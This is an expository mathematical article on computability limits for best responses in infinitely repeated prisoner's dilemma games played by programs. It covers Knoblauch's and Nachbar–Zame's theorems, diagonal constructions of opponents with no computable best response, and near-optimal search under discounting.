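# Computability limits on checking whether a policy is optimal in repeated games

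## Repeated games played by programs, and three questions about a best response

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, each seeing what the other did before. Game theorists use repeated games to study behavior that a single encounter cannot support, such as cooperation that rests on the threat of retaliation. The standard theory lets the players follow any rule. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can and cannot compute, suggests a stricter model in which each player is a program. Such a player has reason to ask whether a different program would do better against its opponent. Whether it could ever know the answer is a mathematical question, and much of the basic work on it dates from the 1980s and 1990s.

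### The stage game, the payoffs and the best response

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat. The most familiar example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* uses the payoffs below, with the player's payoff first in each cell and the opponent's second.

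| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns the player 4 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Defecting is therefore better in either case. The same holds for the opponent, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. In a repeated game, the opponent can also react to what the player did in earlier rounds. It can defect, which limits the player's payoff for the round to at most 1, or cooperate, which lets the player earn up to 4. The opponent has no other way to punish or reward the player, and everything that follows requires only this one.

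A history is the finite record of both players' actions so far. A strategy is a rule that gives the next action for every finite history, including histories that the rule itself would never bring about. Two deterministic strategies between them fix the entire infinite course of play, and with it an infinite sequence of payoffs $u_1, u_2, u_3, \ldots$ for the player. To compare strategies one has to turn that sequence into a single number, and the literature does so in two ways. The long-run average payoff (the "limit of means") is

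$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t .$$

The limit inferior is there because the averages need not settle. Suppose that payoffs of 4 and 1 come in alternating blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds. The average then swings for ever between about 3 and about 2, and the limit inferior is 2, the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The discounted payoff, with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, is

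$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{\,t-1}u_t ,$$

where the factor 1−δ keeps the total on the scale of one round, so that a steady 3 per round is worth 3.

The best strategy can depend on which of the two criteria is used. For example, an opponent might cooperate until the player first defects, then defect forever. Against this opponent, a player who always cooperates earns 3 under either criterion. A player who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a long-run average of 1 and a discounted payoff of 4 − 3δ. Cooperating is therefore better under the long-run average, but under discounting it is better only when δ is above 1/3. The discounted payoff from defecting is 1.3 at δ = 0.9 and 3.4 at δ = 0.2.

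Scattered losses can also leave the long-run average unchanged. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player who always defects averages 4, and so does a player who defects except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By round 1,024 the second player has lost eleven points, about a hundredth of a point per round, and the loss per round keeps shrinking towards zero. Under discounting, each of those rounds of cooperation permanently lowers the total.

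A best response to a given opponent is a strategy that earns the player at least as much against it as any other strategy, including those no program could follow. The player can never average more than 4, so the attainable payoffs have a least upper bound. An ε-best response earns within ε of that bound, and one exists for every ε above zero, but an exact best response may not exist. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, construct opponents against which every strategy earns a slightly lower long-run average than some other strategy. In the discounted case, Fortnow and Whang call a strategy optimal when any other strategy's advantage over it vanishes as δ approaches 1, which differs from being best at one fixed δ.

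### What no program can decide

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of rules and a head that moves along an unlimited tape of cells. At each step, the head reads a symbol, writes one and moves one cell left or right. According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute every function that any algorithm can compute. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) uses this thesis to treat any algorithmic agent as a Turing machine. The thesis is not a theorem, because it relates a precise notion to an informal one, but hardly anyone in the field disputes it. From here on, "program" and "Turing machine" mean the same thing.

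A strategy is computable if some Turing machine, given any history, halts with an action. Fortnow and Whang point out that there are uncountably many strategies but only countably many computable ones, so nearly all strategies are uncomputable. Counting alone does not show that the best strategy against some program is uncomputable. Proving that requires a specific task that no program can do, usually one derived from the halting problem.

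Every program is a finite text, so one can number the programs 0, 1, 2, ... and give a program's number, its index, as input to another program or to itself. The halting problem is to decide whether program *i* ever halts on input *n*. No program decides this correctly in all cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out the proof. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then one could write a program G that, on input *x*, uses H to check whether program *x* halts on its own index. G halts if H outputs "no" and loops forever if H outputs "yes". Since G is a program, it has an index *j*. If G halts on *j*, H must have output "no", and if G never halts on *j*, H must have output "yes". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

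A question is decidable if some program always answers it correctly, and semi-decidable if some program halts exactly when the answer is yes. The halting problem is semi-decidable, because one can run program *i* on input *n* and answer "yes" if it halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Emil Post with the result that a question is decidable if both it and its negation are semi-decidable, because one can run the two searches side by side until one stops. Since the halting problem is not decidable, its negation cannot be semi-decidable, so no program halts in exactly the cases where program *i* runs for ever on input *n*.

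A hard opponent in a repeated game must be able to detect a wrong choice whichever action the player takes, so the constructions use a pair of sets. Set A contains the programs that halt on their own index and output 0, and set B contains those that halt on their own index with any other output. The sets are disjoint, and programs that never halt on their own index belong to neither. Each set is semi-decidable, since one can run the program on its own index and check the output. The pair is also recursively inseparable, which means that no decidable set contains all of A and none of B.

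Dargaj and Simonsen, who build their opponents from this pair, state the inseparability as a standard fact. The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a decidable set C contained all of A and none of B. Then there is a program that, on input *n*, outputs 1 if *n* is in C and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input because C is decidable. Let *k* be its index.

- If *k* is in C, the program outputs 1 on its own index. That puts *k* in B, and C contains nothing from B.
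- If *k* is not in C, the program outputs 0 on its own index. That puts *k* in A, and C contains everything in A.

Both cases are contradictory, so C does not exist, even though it only had to sort the programs that halt and could give any answer for those that never halt.

### Existence, finding and checking

Discussions of optimal play by programs often conflate three questions. Suppose an opponent's strategy is computable and some best response to it exists. The existence question is whether any program plays a best response. The finding question is whether a program can read the opponent's code and produce a best response. The checking question is whether a program can read the opponent's code and a given policy, and correctly report whether that policy is a best response.

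The existence question is sensible for a single opponent, but the finding and checking questions have trivial answers in that case. If the opponent has a computable best response, some program prints that response because it has the text built in. For one policy and one opponent, the correct verdict is either "yes" or "no", and one of two very short programs prints it. These programs don't help an agent that does not know which one to trust. The finding question therefore asks for one method that works on every opponent in some class, and the checking question asks for one method that is right about every policy in some class, whether against a single opponent or many.

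The sets A and B can be used to construct opponents that all have simple best responses, even though no program can find a best response to each of them from its code. For each program *e*, define an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates while running *e* on *e*'s own index, one more step each round. If *e* halts with output 0 and the player defected in round 1, the opponent defects for ever. If *e* halts with another output and the player cooperated in round 1, it also defects for ever. Otherwise it keeps cooperating. Under the long-run average, either "always defect" or "cooperate once, then always defect" is a best response to each opponent, and it is worth 4. Suppose a program could find a best response from the opponent's code. Then the set of all *e* for which the policy it finds cooperates in round 1 would be decidable. This set would contain all of A, because defecting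 in round 1 against those opponents leads to an average of at most 1, and it would contain none of B. No decidable set does both, so no such program exists.

The opponent needs both threats because, if it punished only a first-round defection, the player could always cooperate in round 1 and be safe without knowing anything about *e*.

Results on the finding question are older than those on existence. Swart and Richards (1986), in *On the Inference of Strategies (revised)*, showed that determining an optimal defence to an arbitrary Turing machine strategy is undecidable. For opponents with finitely many states, they gave a procedure that detects the strategy and develops a defence, but it never terminates. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, considered normal-form games played by Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input,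 and proved that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. Anderlini attributes this result to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational, which is closer to the checking question.

If no program plays a best response to some opponent, checking programs against that opponent is easy, since the answer is always "no". Checking becomes difficult when some program does play a best response and the checker must distinguish it from programs that do not. By Rice's theorem, a property that depends only on the function a program computes is undecidable unless every program has it or none does. Halting on every history is such a property, so a checker could not even decide which programs are strategies. This difficulty is separate from whether a policy is optimal, so a fair version of the question assumes that the policy always returns an action.

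The promise does not remove the obstacle. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example from outside repeated games. It has two worlds, both deterministic and trivial to compute, and a policy for each program *e*. At every step the policy runs *e* for a limited time. If it has detected that *e* halts and has not yet taken an action called "reveal", it takes that action; otherwise it waits. Every such policy returns each action in finite time, yet no algorithm can approximate, for all computable policies, the value of an objective that ranks revealing above waiting and meets a monotonicity condition. The difficulty comes from the policy, so it arises even when the world is very simple.

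Even when programs can solve both problems, checking that a strategy is optimal and deciding whether an optimal strategy exists may differ in difficulty. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) studies games on finite graphs in which automata encode the players' preferences. In these games, verifying that a given finite-memory strategy is optimal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. The paper's method for deciding whether an optimal strategy exists takes doubly exponential time, but the only lower bound it proves is PSPACE-hardness, so the two problems could still be close in difficulty.

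All of this assumes that the player has its opponent's code. A player with only a probability distribution over opponents faces a further difficulty, even if each possible opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) reduces finding a best response to such a mixture to a decision problem under partial observation. Solving problems of that type exactly is undecidable in general. But the reduction does not by itself show that finding the best response is undecidable, because it goes from the game to the partial-observation problem and not the other way.

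### Senses of "bounded", and the search for a closed class

Much of this literature is described as work on bounded rationality, but it uses "bounded" in several senses. In the loosest sense, a bounded player is any program that halts with an action, however much time and memory it uses. A stricter sense limits time, as in Fortnow and Whang's polynomial-time strategies, which some Turing machine can carry out using at most *p*(*r*) steps between rounds *r* and *r* + 1, for some polynomial *p*.

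A limit on memory is tighter still. A finite automaton has a finite number of states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other player's action together determine the next state. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, needs two states. Fortnow and Whang note that the set of all strategies strictly contains the computable ones, which strictly contain the polynomial-time ones, which strictly contain those carried out by finite automata.

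*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) uses a different sense of "bounded". Each player picks a finite automaton, aiming first for the highest average payoff and then, subject to that, for the fewest states. This model penalizes complexity, whereas the others cap it. A theorem proved for one sense of "bounded" may fail for another. It also matters which side is bounded, because restricting the opponent makes the player's task easier, while restricting the player makes it harder. Swart and Richards found that the optimal defence against a counter machine (in effect, an automaton with a counter attached) need not be finite-state, contrary to an earlier conjecture.

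Economists turned to Turing machines because of a defect in the automaton model, which Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, describe as a failure of closure. Every automaton has a best response that is itself an automaton. When the opponent's action depends only on the last few rounds, for example, the player needs to track only those rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves for discounted games that picking the best action for each possible recent past does as well as any strategy with unlimited memory. But there may be no automaton that can carry out the search for a best response, so a modeller who assumes that players are automata and choose their automata well also assumes computing power that automata lack. Turing machines can always do this search, so it looked as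 though players modelled as Turing machines could both choose their strategies and carry them out. Nachbar and Zame showed that closure fails for Turing machines too. In a large class of discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some Turing machine strategies do not even have a best response that a Turing machine can play. Vicki Knoblauch had already proved the corresponding result for the prisoner's dilemma under the long-run average payoff.

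## An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma that no program answers optimally

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some programs have no best response that another program could play. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for the long-run average payoff, using two computable opponents. The first has no best response at all, even for a player with unlimited computing power, because every strategy against it does slightly worse than some other strategy. The second has a best response, but no program can play it.

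Knoblauch's theorem goes further than the results on finding a best response. *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* shows that no one machine plays correctly whatever its opponent chooses, but each opponent could still have some machine that answers it correctly, as every opponent in the previous section's family did. Knoblauch's theorem shows that there is a single opponent to which no program is a best response, even if the programmer can study the opponent's code for as long as they like.

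Dargaj and Simonsen construct opponents of both kinds for a large class of games, and the two opponents below follow their constructions. As before, the player earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect, and 0 by cooperating against a defector.

### An opponent that pays more for waiting

The waiting opponent defects in every round until the player has defected once. Call the round of that first defection *t*. After round *t*, the opponent cooperates except in rounds whose number is a multiple of *t* + 1. A program can carry out this strategy, since it only has to search the history for the player's first defection and then do a division.

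After its first defection, the player has nothing left to influence. The opponent's later actions depend only on *t*, so the player does best to defect in every round, earning 4 when the opponent cooperates and 1 when it defects. In every block of *t* + 1 rounds the opponent cooperates *t* times and defects once. The player's long-run average is therefore

$$\frac{1+4t}{t+1}\;=\;4-\frac{3}{t+1}.$$

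A later first defection gives a higher average, but the player earns nothing before then because it is cooperating against a defector. The table shows this trade-off for a player who defects in every round from round *t* onwards.

| Round of first defection | Total after 30 rounds | Total after 2,000 rounds | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 4,997 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 76 | 7,365 | 3.7 |
| 99 | 0 | 7,545 | 3.97 |
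| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 30 rounds, a player who waits until round 99 has gained nothing from waiting, but by round 2,000 that player is ahead of the others and stays ahead. Waiting loses a fixed number of points, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero as the game continues, while the gain is permanent.

No best response exists, even among uncomputable strategies, because every strategy has a better one. A strategy that never defects averages 0. A strategy that first defects in round *t* averages at most 4 − 3/(*t* + 1), and a player who waits one more round and then always defects beats that maximum by 3/((*t* + 1)(*t* + 2)).

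The lack of an optimum matters little to a player who will accept an average slightly below 4. Waiting until round 299 and then always defecting averages 3.99, and longer waits bring the average arbitrarily close to 4. Each of these strategies is a very short program, so an ε-best response is computable for every ε above zero. The example also depends on a payoff criterion that ignores how long the player waits. Discounting penalizes each round of waiting, and a best response then exists.

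The opponent must remember *t*, which can be arbitrarily large, so no finite automaton can carry out its strategy. This is consistent with the earlier observation that every automaton has a best response.

In this construction the player makes only one irrevocable choice. A player who defected in round 1 can get at most 2.5, and always defecting achieves this, so the player has an optimal continuation from then on. Fortnow and Whang constructed an opponent, computable in polynomial time, against which the player never has an optimal continuation. Whatever has happened so far, the player can always improve on its current plan by waiting again.

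### An opponent that sets tests

The testing opponent starts by cooperating. Rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are test rounds, in which the opponent will later punish one of the player's two actions, depending on what some program turns out to do. Round 2ⁿ is the test about program *n*, and the sets A and B from the previous section determine the correct action:

- If program *n* halts on its own index with output 0, it belongs to A, and the player must cooperate in round 2ⁿ.
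- If program *n* halts on its own index with any other output, it belongs to B, and the player must defect in round 2ⁿ.
- If program *n* never halts on its own index, either action is safe.

The testing opponent defects forever once it finds that the player gave a wrong answer. It asks the same player all of the questions in one game, whereas each opponent in the previous section's family asked only one, in round 1.

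With A and B, every wrong answer concerns a program that halts, and a computable opponent can confirm that it halts by running it for long enough. A simpler rule, to cooperate if program *n* halts and defect if it runs for ever, would not work, because the opponent could never confirm that a program runs for ever.

Before round *T* + 1, the opponent goes through the test rounds up to round *T*. For the test in round 2ⁿ, it runs program *n* on input *n* for *T* − *n* steps. If the program halts within those steps and its output shows that the player's action in round 2ⁿ was wrong, the opponent defects. If it finds no wrong answer in any test, it cooperates. Each simulation stops after a known number of steps, so the opponent always reaches a decision. The strategy also takes little computation. After 1,000 rounds there have been ten tests, in rounds 1 to 512, and the opponent simulates fewer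 than 10,000 steps in all.

The opponent checks only whether the program halts within a limit that grows by one step each round, so it never has to predict whether the program will eventually halt. If the player answers wrongly about a program that halts after *k* steps, the opponent detects the error once *T* has reached both 2ⁿ and *n* + *k*. It then detects the error in every later round and punishes the player forever, because a program that halts within some number of steps also halts within any larger number.

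The opponent can take a long time to discover a mistake. Suppose that program 20 halts on its own index after five billion steps, with output 0. The test about it takes place in round 1,048,576, and the correct action is to cooperate. If the player defects instead, and has made no other mistake, the opponent keeps cooperating for almost five billion more rounds and starts to defect in round 5,000,000,021. The player's average payoff may be close to 4 at that point, but it is at most about 1.3 once the game has lasted ten times as long, and at most about 1.03 after a hundred times as long.

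The player may compute for any finite time between rounds. It can run program *n* for many more than 2ⁿ steps before it acts, and if the program halts in that time, the player learns its output. Otherwise, the player has to choose an action without knowing whether the program will halt, or with what output.

The general construction in Dargaj and Simonsen defines two test actions by their payoffs and allows them to be the same action. In the prisoner's dilemma both are "defect", so a player who always defects would pass every test and the argument would fail. The testing opponent described here therefore uses the tests from a later construction in the same paper, designed for pairs of strategies that are best responses to each other. That construction requires two different test actions and puts the tests in rounds that are powers of two. The opponent cooperates between tests. The construction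 does not show that an opponent would have any reason of its own to play like this, and Dargaj and Simonsen remark that nobody has shown Knoblauch's opponent to be part of a Nash equilibrium.

### A best response that earns 4

One strategy cooperates in round 2ⁿ if program *n* is in A and defects in every other round. It passes every test because it cooperates for all programs in A and defects for all programs in B, and either move passes for the remaining programs. The opponent therefore cooperates forever, and the player earns 3 in each round where it cooperates and 4 in each round where it defects.

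As with the scattered losses in the previous section, giving up a point in some of these rounds does not lower the long-run average. After *T* rounds, the average is at least

$$4-\frac{\log_2 T+1}{T},$$

which tends to 4. No strategy can average more than 4, so this one is a best response.

The opponent could instead set a test in every round. A player who knew A would then earn either 3 or 4 each round, which is still far better than being punished, and the rest of the argument would still hold. Spacing the tests out makes the best payoff exactly 4, however many programs are in A. It also lets the construction work in games where the correct test action lowers the player's payoff by much more than one point.

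The strategy requires knowing which programs belong to A. This is not computable, but it is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the correct answer, although there may be no sign that a guess is final. For each *n*, the program starts with the guess "defect", runs program *n* on input *n*, and changes the guess to "cooperate" if program *n* halts with output 0, so the guess changes at most once. These guesses would be enough if the player could revise its past actions, but the opponent responds to the action recorded in round 2ⁿ.

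### Why every program fails a test

This strategy is uncomputable, and so is every other strategy that passes every test, because A and B are recursively inseparable. There is therefore no computable best response. Showing that one such strategy is uncomputable would not be enough, since the player is free to do anything when program *n* never halts, and another strategy might pass every test without deciding membership in A.

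Suppose that a program playing against the testing opponent never gives a wrong answer about a program that halts. Then the opponent cooperates in every round. Let C be the set of all *n* for which the player cooperates in round 2ⁿ. C is decidable, because for each *n* an algorithm can compute the player's move in finite time by running the player's program on the histories that arise when the opponent always cooperates. C contains all of A, because the player cooperates in those tests, and nothing from B, because the player defects in those. No decidable set has these properties, so no such player exists.

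The diagonal argument behind inseparability also gives, for each computable player, a specific test that the player fails. Given such a player, we can write a program that, on input *n*, simulates the player's game against the testing opponent up to round 2ⁿ, then outputs 1 if the player cooperates in that round and 0 if the player defects. Both strategies are computable, so the program always halts. Let *k* be its index. If the player cooperates in round 2ᵏ, the program outputs 1 on input *k*, which puts *k* in B, so the player should have defected. If the player defects, the program outputs 0, which puts *k* in A, so the player should have cooperated.

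Recognising program *k* does not help the player. If the player has a special rule for round 2ᵏ, the simulation includes that rule. If the player tries to run program *k* to the end before acting, it must simulate its own decision, which requires another simulation, and so on without end. The player then never acts, so its program does not carry out a strategy.

The player makes infinitely many mistakes like this one, because one can write the same simulation in infinitely many ways, for example by adding instructions that have no effect. Each version has its own index, and the player gives the wrong answer in the test about each one.

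If the player gives even one wrong answer, the opponent eventually discovers the mistake, because the program in question halts, and then defects forever. From then on the player earns at most 1 per round. Every computable player therefore has a long-run average payoff of at most 1, compared with 4 for the best response. Short programs could get arbitrarily close to the best attainable payoff against the waiting opponent, but every program falls at least three points short of it against the testing opponent.

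Even a simple program can average 1. A player who always defects earns at least 1 in every round, and since its strategy is computable, it averages exactly 1. It gives a wrong answer for every program in A and doesn't use the opponent's code. A more elaborate program that studies the code and passes many tests will average no more than 1.

A best response must do at least as well as every other strategy, including uncomputable ones, so the three-point gap is what the player loses by being restricted to programs. Better information about the opponent would not close the gap, because the player already has the opponent's complete code. Someone could object that a player should not be blamed for falling short of a strategy that no program can carry out. If strategies were compared only with programs, "always defect" would be optimal against the testing opponent, but no program would be optimal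 against the waiting opponent, because for every program there is a better one.

Tossing a coin in each test round does not help the player either. Infinitely many programs halt on their own index, and the player guesses wrong about each of them with probability one half. The probability of guessing right about all of them is zero, so the opponent almost surely ends up defecting for ever. More sophisticated uses of randomness need a separate argument. Dargaj and Simonsen treat only deterministic strategies and leave randomised ones for future work.

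### Storing the first million answers

A program can delay its first mistake by storing the answers. The correct actions in the first million tests make up a list of a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, and a program with that list built in makes no mistake before round 2^1,000,000, a number with 301,030 digits. Each such list exists, and so does a program that contains it, but no general method produces the lists.

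The program could work with much less information. It needs only a count of how many of the first million programs halt on their own index, which fits in 20 bits. The player runs all million programs side by side until that many have halted. The others will never halt, so the player now has the correct answer to every test. This could take an enormous amount of time, but a computable player may take any finite time before it acts.

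Under the long-run average, the list gains the player nothing. The program with the list is still a program, so it gives a wrong answer in some later test, and the opponent eventually starts to defect for ever. From then on the average falls towards 1 or below, however long the player was safe beforehand. The limit inferior ignores any finite stretch of play, so a player who passes a million tests before failing and always defects once the punishment starts gets the same value, 1, as a player who always defects. A longer list would only postpone the failure. The player would need a list that kept growing and stayed correct for ever, and a program that could extend its own list in that way would separate A from B.

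In a game with a known last round, a player can store the best sequence of actions and play it, as Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) point out in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*. They credit Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson with observing in 1986 that one Turing machine can easily compute a best response to another in a finitely repeated game. A brute-force method is to run the opponent against every possible sequence of the player's actions and keep the one with the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma there are 1,024 sequences for ten rounds and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. The search always ends, though it soon becomes infeasible in practice as the number of rounds grows.

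Knoblauch's theorem therefore holds only for infinitely repeated games. The three-point gap also requires a payoff criterion under which a player gains nothing by postponing its first punished mistake. A player who cares only about the first 2^1,000,000 rounds can do almost perfectly against the testing opponent, given the right 20 bits. Discounting gives early rounds more weight than late ones, so a late punishment lowers the total payoff only slightly, and a player who avoids punishment for long enough comes close to the best attainable payoff.

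## Discounted payoffs, where a near-optimum is computable and the exact one may not be

The longer an opponent takes to punish a mistake, the less the punishment matters to a player who discounts future payoffs. A program can therefore play almost optimally against any computable opponent, which is impossible when payoffs are averaged over the long run. However, Nachbar and Zame proved that in many discounted games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable exact best response.

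### Existence and ties

Under discounting, every opponent has a best response, even the waiting opponent, which has none under the long-run average. After a history *h*, let *V*(*h*) be the least upper bound of the discounted payoffs the player can still achieve, on the scale of one round. If the player takes action *a*, it earns *u*(*h*, *a*) in this round and reaches a longer history *ha*, so the most that *a* can lead to is

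$$Q(h,a)=(1-\delta)\,u(h,a)+\delta\,V(ha).$$

*V*(*h*) is the larger of the two *Q* values, so a player who always takes an action with the larger *Q* value loses no value in any round. For any *T*, a shortfall from *V*(*h*) can therefore come only from the rounds after the first *T*. Those rounds have a total weight of δ^T, so the shortfall is at most 4δ^T. This bound holds for every *T* and tends to zero as *T* grows, so the shortfall is zero.

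Against a computable opponent, a program can calculate each *Q* value to any accuracy. If the two values differ, the program will eventually determine which is larger. If they are equal, either action is optimal, but the program can keep refining its estimates forever without reaching a decision, because it cannot distinguish an exact tie from a difference smaller than its current margin of error.

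If an optimal player faced only finitely many ties, a program could store the right choices for them. So if an opponent has no computable best response, every optimal player must face infinitely many ties against it.

### The theorem, and the problem of late punishment

Dargaj and Simonsen describe the games in Nachbar and Zame's class as paradoxical in the way the prisoner's dilemma is, with rational players earning less than they would if both were forced to act irrationally. Nachbar and Zame's proof uses recursively inseparable sets, like the proofs for the long-run average. Unlike Knoblauch's proof, it also requires the strategies to form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that after every history each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Their conditions on the game are sufficient, and they conjectured that the conditions are not necessary.

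The testing opponent from the previous section does not prove the theorem, because its punishments can come too late. Suppose that the correct action in a test is to cooperate. Defecting instead earns the player one extra point immediately. If the opponent starts to punish *d* rounds later, the player loses at most 3 points in each round from then on, which at the time of the test is worth at most

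$$\frac{3\,\delta^{d}}{1-\delta}.$$

This is less than one point once *d* reaches 33 at δ = 0.9, or 568 at δ = 0.99. If the program takes longer than that to halt, the player does better by giving the wrong answer and accepting the punishment. A best response no longer has to pass every test, so it no longer separates A from B.

### An opponent that repays the cost of cooperating

The conflict disappears if the opponent makes up for the point the player loses by cooperating. The opponent below does this when δ is exactly 1/3. It is a simple illustration, not Nachbar and Zame's construction, and it is not part of an equilibrium.

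The opponent divides the game into blocks of three rounds, numbered from 0, and uses block *n* to test the player on program *n*:

- In the test round, the opponent cooperates. The rule for the correct action is the same as the testing opponent's.
- In the repayment round, the opponent repeats the player's action from the test round.
- In the reward round, the opponent cooperates.

The opponent checks earlier answers in the way the testing opponent does, and defects for ever once it discovers a wrong one.

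The player's actions in the repayment and reward rounds have no later consequences, so it does best to defect in both. Without punishment, the payoffs in one block are as follows, with the total discounted to the start of the block.

| Player's action in the test | Test round | Repayment round | Reward round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 + 4/3 + 4/9 = 43/9 |
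| Defect | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 + 1/3 + 4/9 = 43/9 |

Cooperating loses the player one point in the test round and gains it three in the next, which at δ = 1/3 are worth exactly one point in the test round. A player who is never punished and defects outside the tests therefore earns 43/13, or about 3.31, whichever answers it gives.

The answers don't directly affect the player's payoff, so even a very late punishment makes a wrong answer worse than a right one. Once punishment starts, the player earns at most 1 per round. Without punishment, a player who always defected would earn at least 1 in every round and 4 in each reward round. The best responses are therefore exactly the strategies that answer correctly about every program that halts and defect in all other rounds. A program that played one of them would separate A from B, so no best response is computable. The infinitely many ties come from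 the tests about programs that never halt, where either answer gives the same payoff.

The same design works for some larger discount factors. If the opponent repays *k* rounds after the test, the two answers balance when 3δ^k = 1. With *k* = 10, δ is about 0.896. For other discount factors, a single round of repayment does not balance the answers exactly, and the opponent would have to spread the repayment over several rounds.

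Such an opponent can exist only if the player is patient enough. With these payoffs, cooperating loses one point now and can increase future payoffs by at most 3δ/(1−δ) points. When δ is 1/4 or less, this gain is at most one point, so "always defect" is a best response to every opponent.

### Searching up to a horizon

A program can find a near-optimal strategy against a known computable opponent by choosing a horizon *T* and applying the brute-force search for finitely repeated games to the first *T* rounds, with discounted payoffs. It plays the best sequence it finds, and any actions will do after round *T*.

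Over the first *T* rounds, this strategy earns at least as much as a best response does. A best response can gain on it only in later rounds, where it earns at most 4 per round and the searching player earns at least 0. The difference is therefore at most

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty}4\,\delta^{\,t-1}=4\,\delta^{T}.$$

Any horizon *T* greater than ln(4/ε)/ln(1/δ) keeps the error below ε. The table gives the shortest such horizon for ε = 0.01.

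| Discount factor | Horizon in rounds | Action sequences to try |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 6 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 57 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.99 | 597 | about 5 × 10¹⁷⁹ |
| 0.999 | 5,989 | about 7 × 10¹⁸⁰² |

At δ = 0.9, making the error ten times smaller takes only about 22 more rounds, but each additional round doubles the number of sequences. A computer that tried a billion sequences per second would need about four and a half years for the 57-round search, and no computer could finish the 597-round search. If the player always defects after the horizon, the bound becomes 3δ^T, but this shortens the horizon by only two rounds at δ = 0.9.

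Under discounting, a single program can compute a near-optimal strategy against any opponent. It takes the opponent's code, a discount factor and an ε, and returns an ε-best response. Checking whether a given policy is exactly optimal is still undecidable.

An ε-best response can still be far from optimal late in the game. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and the opponent always cooperates. A player who defects for 57 rounds and then cooperates forever loses only about 0.0025 measured from round 1, but loses a full point in every round from round 58 on. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) therefore uses a stricter standard, the uniform ε-best response, which must be within ε of optimal from every point the player thinks the game could reach.

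A program can meet this standard too, by repeating the search before every round and playing only the first action of the sequence it finds. Each choice loses at most 4δ^T, so the discounted losses total at most 4δ^T/(1−δ). At δ = 0.9, keeping this total below 0.01 requires a horizon of 79 rounds instead of 57.

### No best program

Programs can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best payoff against the repaying opponent, but none reaches it, so for every program some other program does better. The same is true under discounting whenever an opponent has no computable best response. Comparing programs only with one another therefore yields no optimum here, although it made "always defect" optimal against the testing opponent under the long-run average.

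A program that tosses coins cannot play a best response to the repaying opponent either. Nachbar proves that if a randomised strategy is a best response under discounting, so is every deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomised one might take. So if a coin-tossing program played a best response, a deterministic program could play one too, by trying possible sequences of tosses until one produced an action and then taking that action. This is impossible because there is no computable best response to this opponent.

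### Why the search fails for the long-run average

Under discounting, two strategies that lead to the same play for *T* rounds have payoffs within 4δ^T of each other. The long-run average has no such bound, because two strategies can lead to the same play for a million rounds and then average 4 and 1. A search over any finite number of rounds therefore gives no information about the player's long-run average.

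Nachbar's result about randomised strategies depends on discounting for the same reason, and he gives an example where it fails for the long-run average. The opponent has only one action, and the player earns 0 for Left and 1 for Right. After *t* rounds, the player chooses Left with probability 2^−t. This strategy is a best response because the probability of Left quickly approaches 0. But "always Left" uses only actions the player might have taken, and it averages 0.

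### Whether exact optimality matters

The exact result may seem to have little practical importance. Suppose that δ = 1/3 and that a player facing the repaying opponent makes only one mistake, a wrong answer about a program that halts after a million steps. The punishment lowers the player's payoff by less than 10^−477,000 of a point. No one knows the payoffs of a real game that accurately, and a search over 64 sequences already comes within 0.01 of the optimum.

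The computation needed for the approximation depends heavily on δ, because the required horizon is roughly ln(4/ε)/(1−δ) when δ is close to 1 and grows without bound as δ approaches 1. Against the testing opponent, any given program eventually earns at most 1 per round, so as δ approaches 1 its discounted payoff falls to 1 or below, while the best attainable payoff rises to 4. No single program is therefore near-optimal for every δ, even though a near-optimal program exists for each one. A program that receives δ as an input can lengthen its search as needed, so this limit applies to a player who must choose a strategy before knowing δ.

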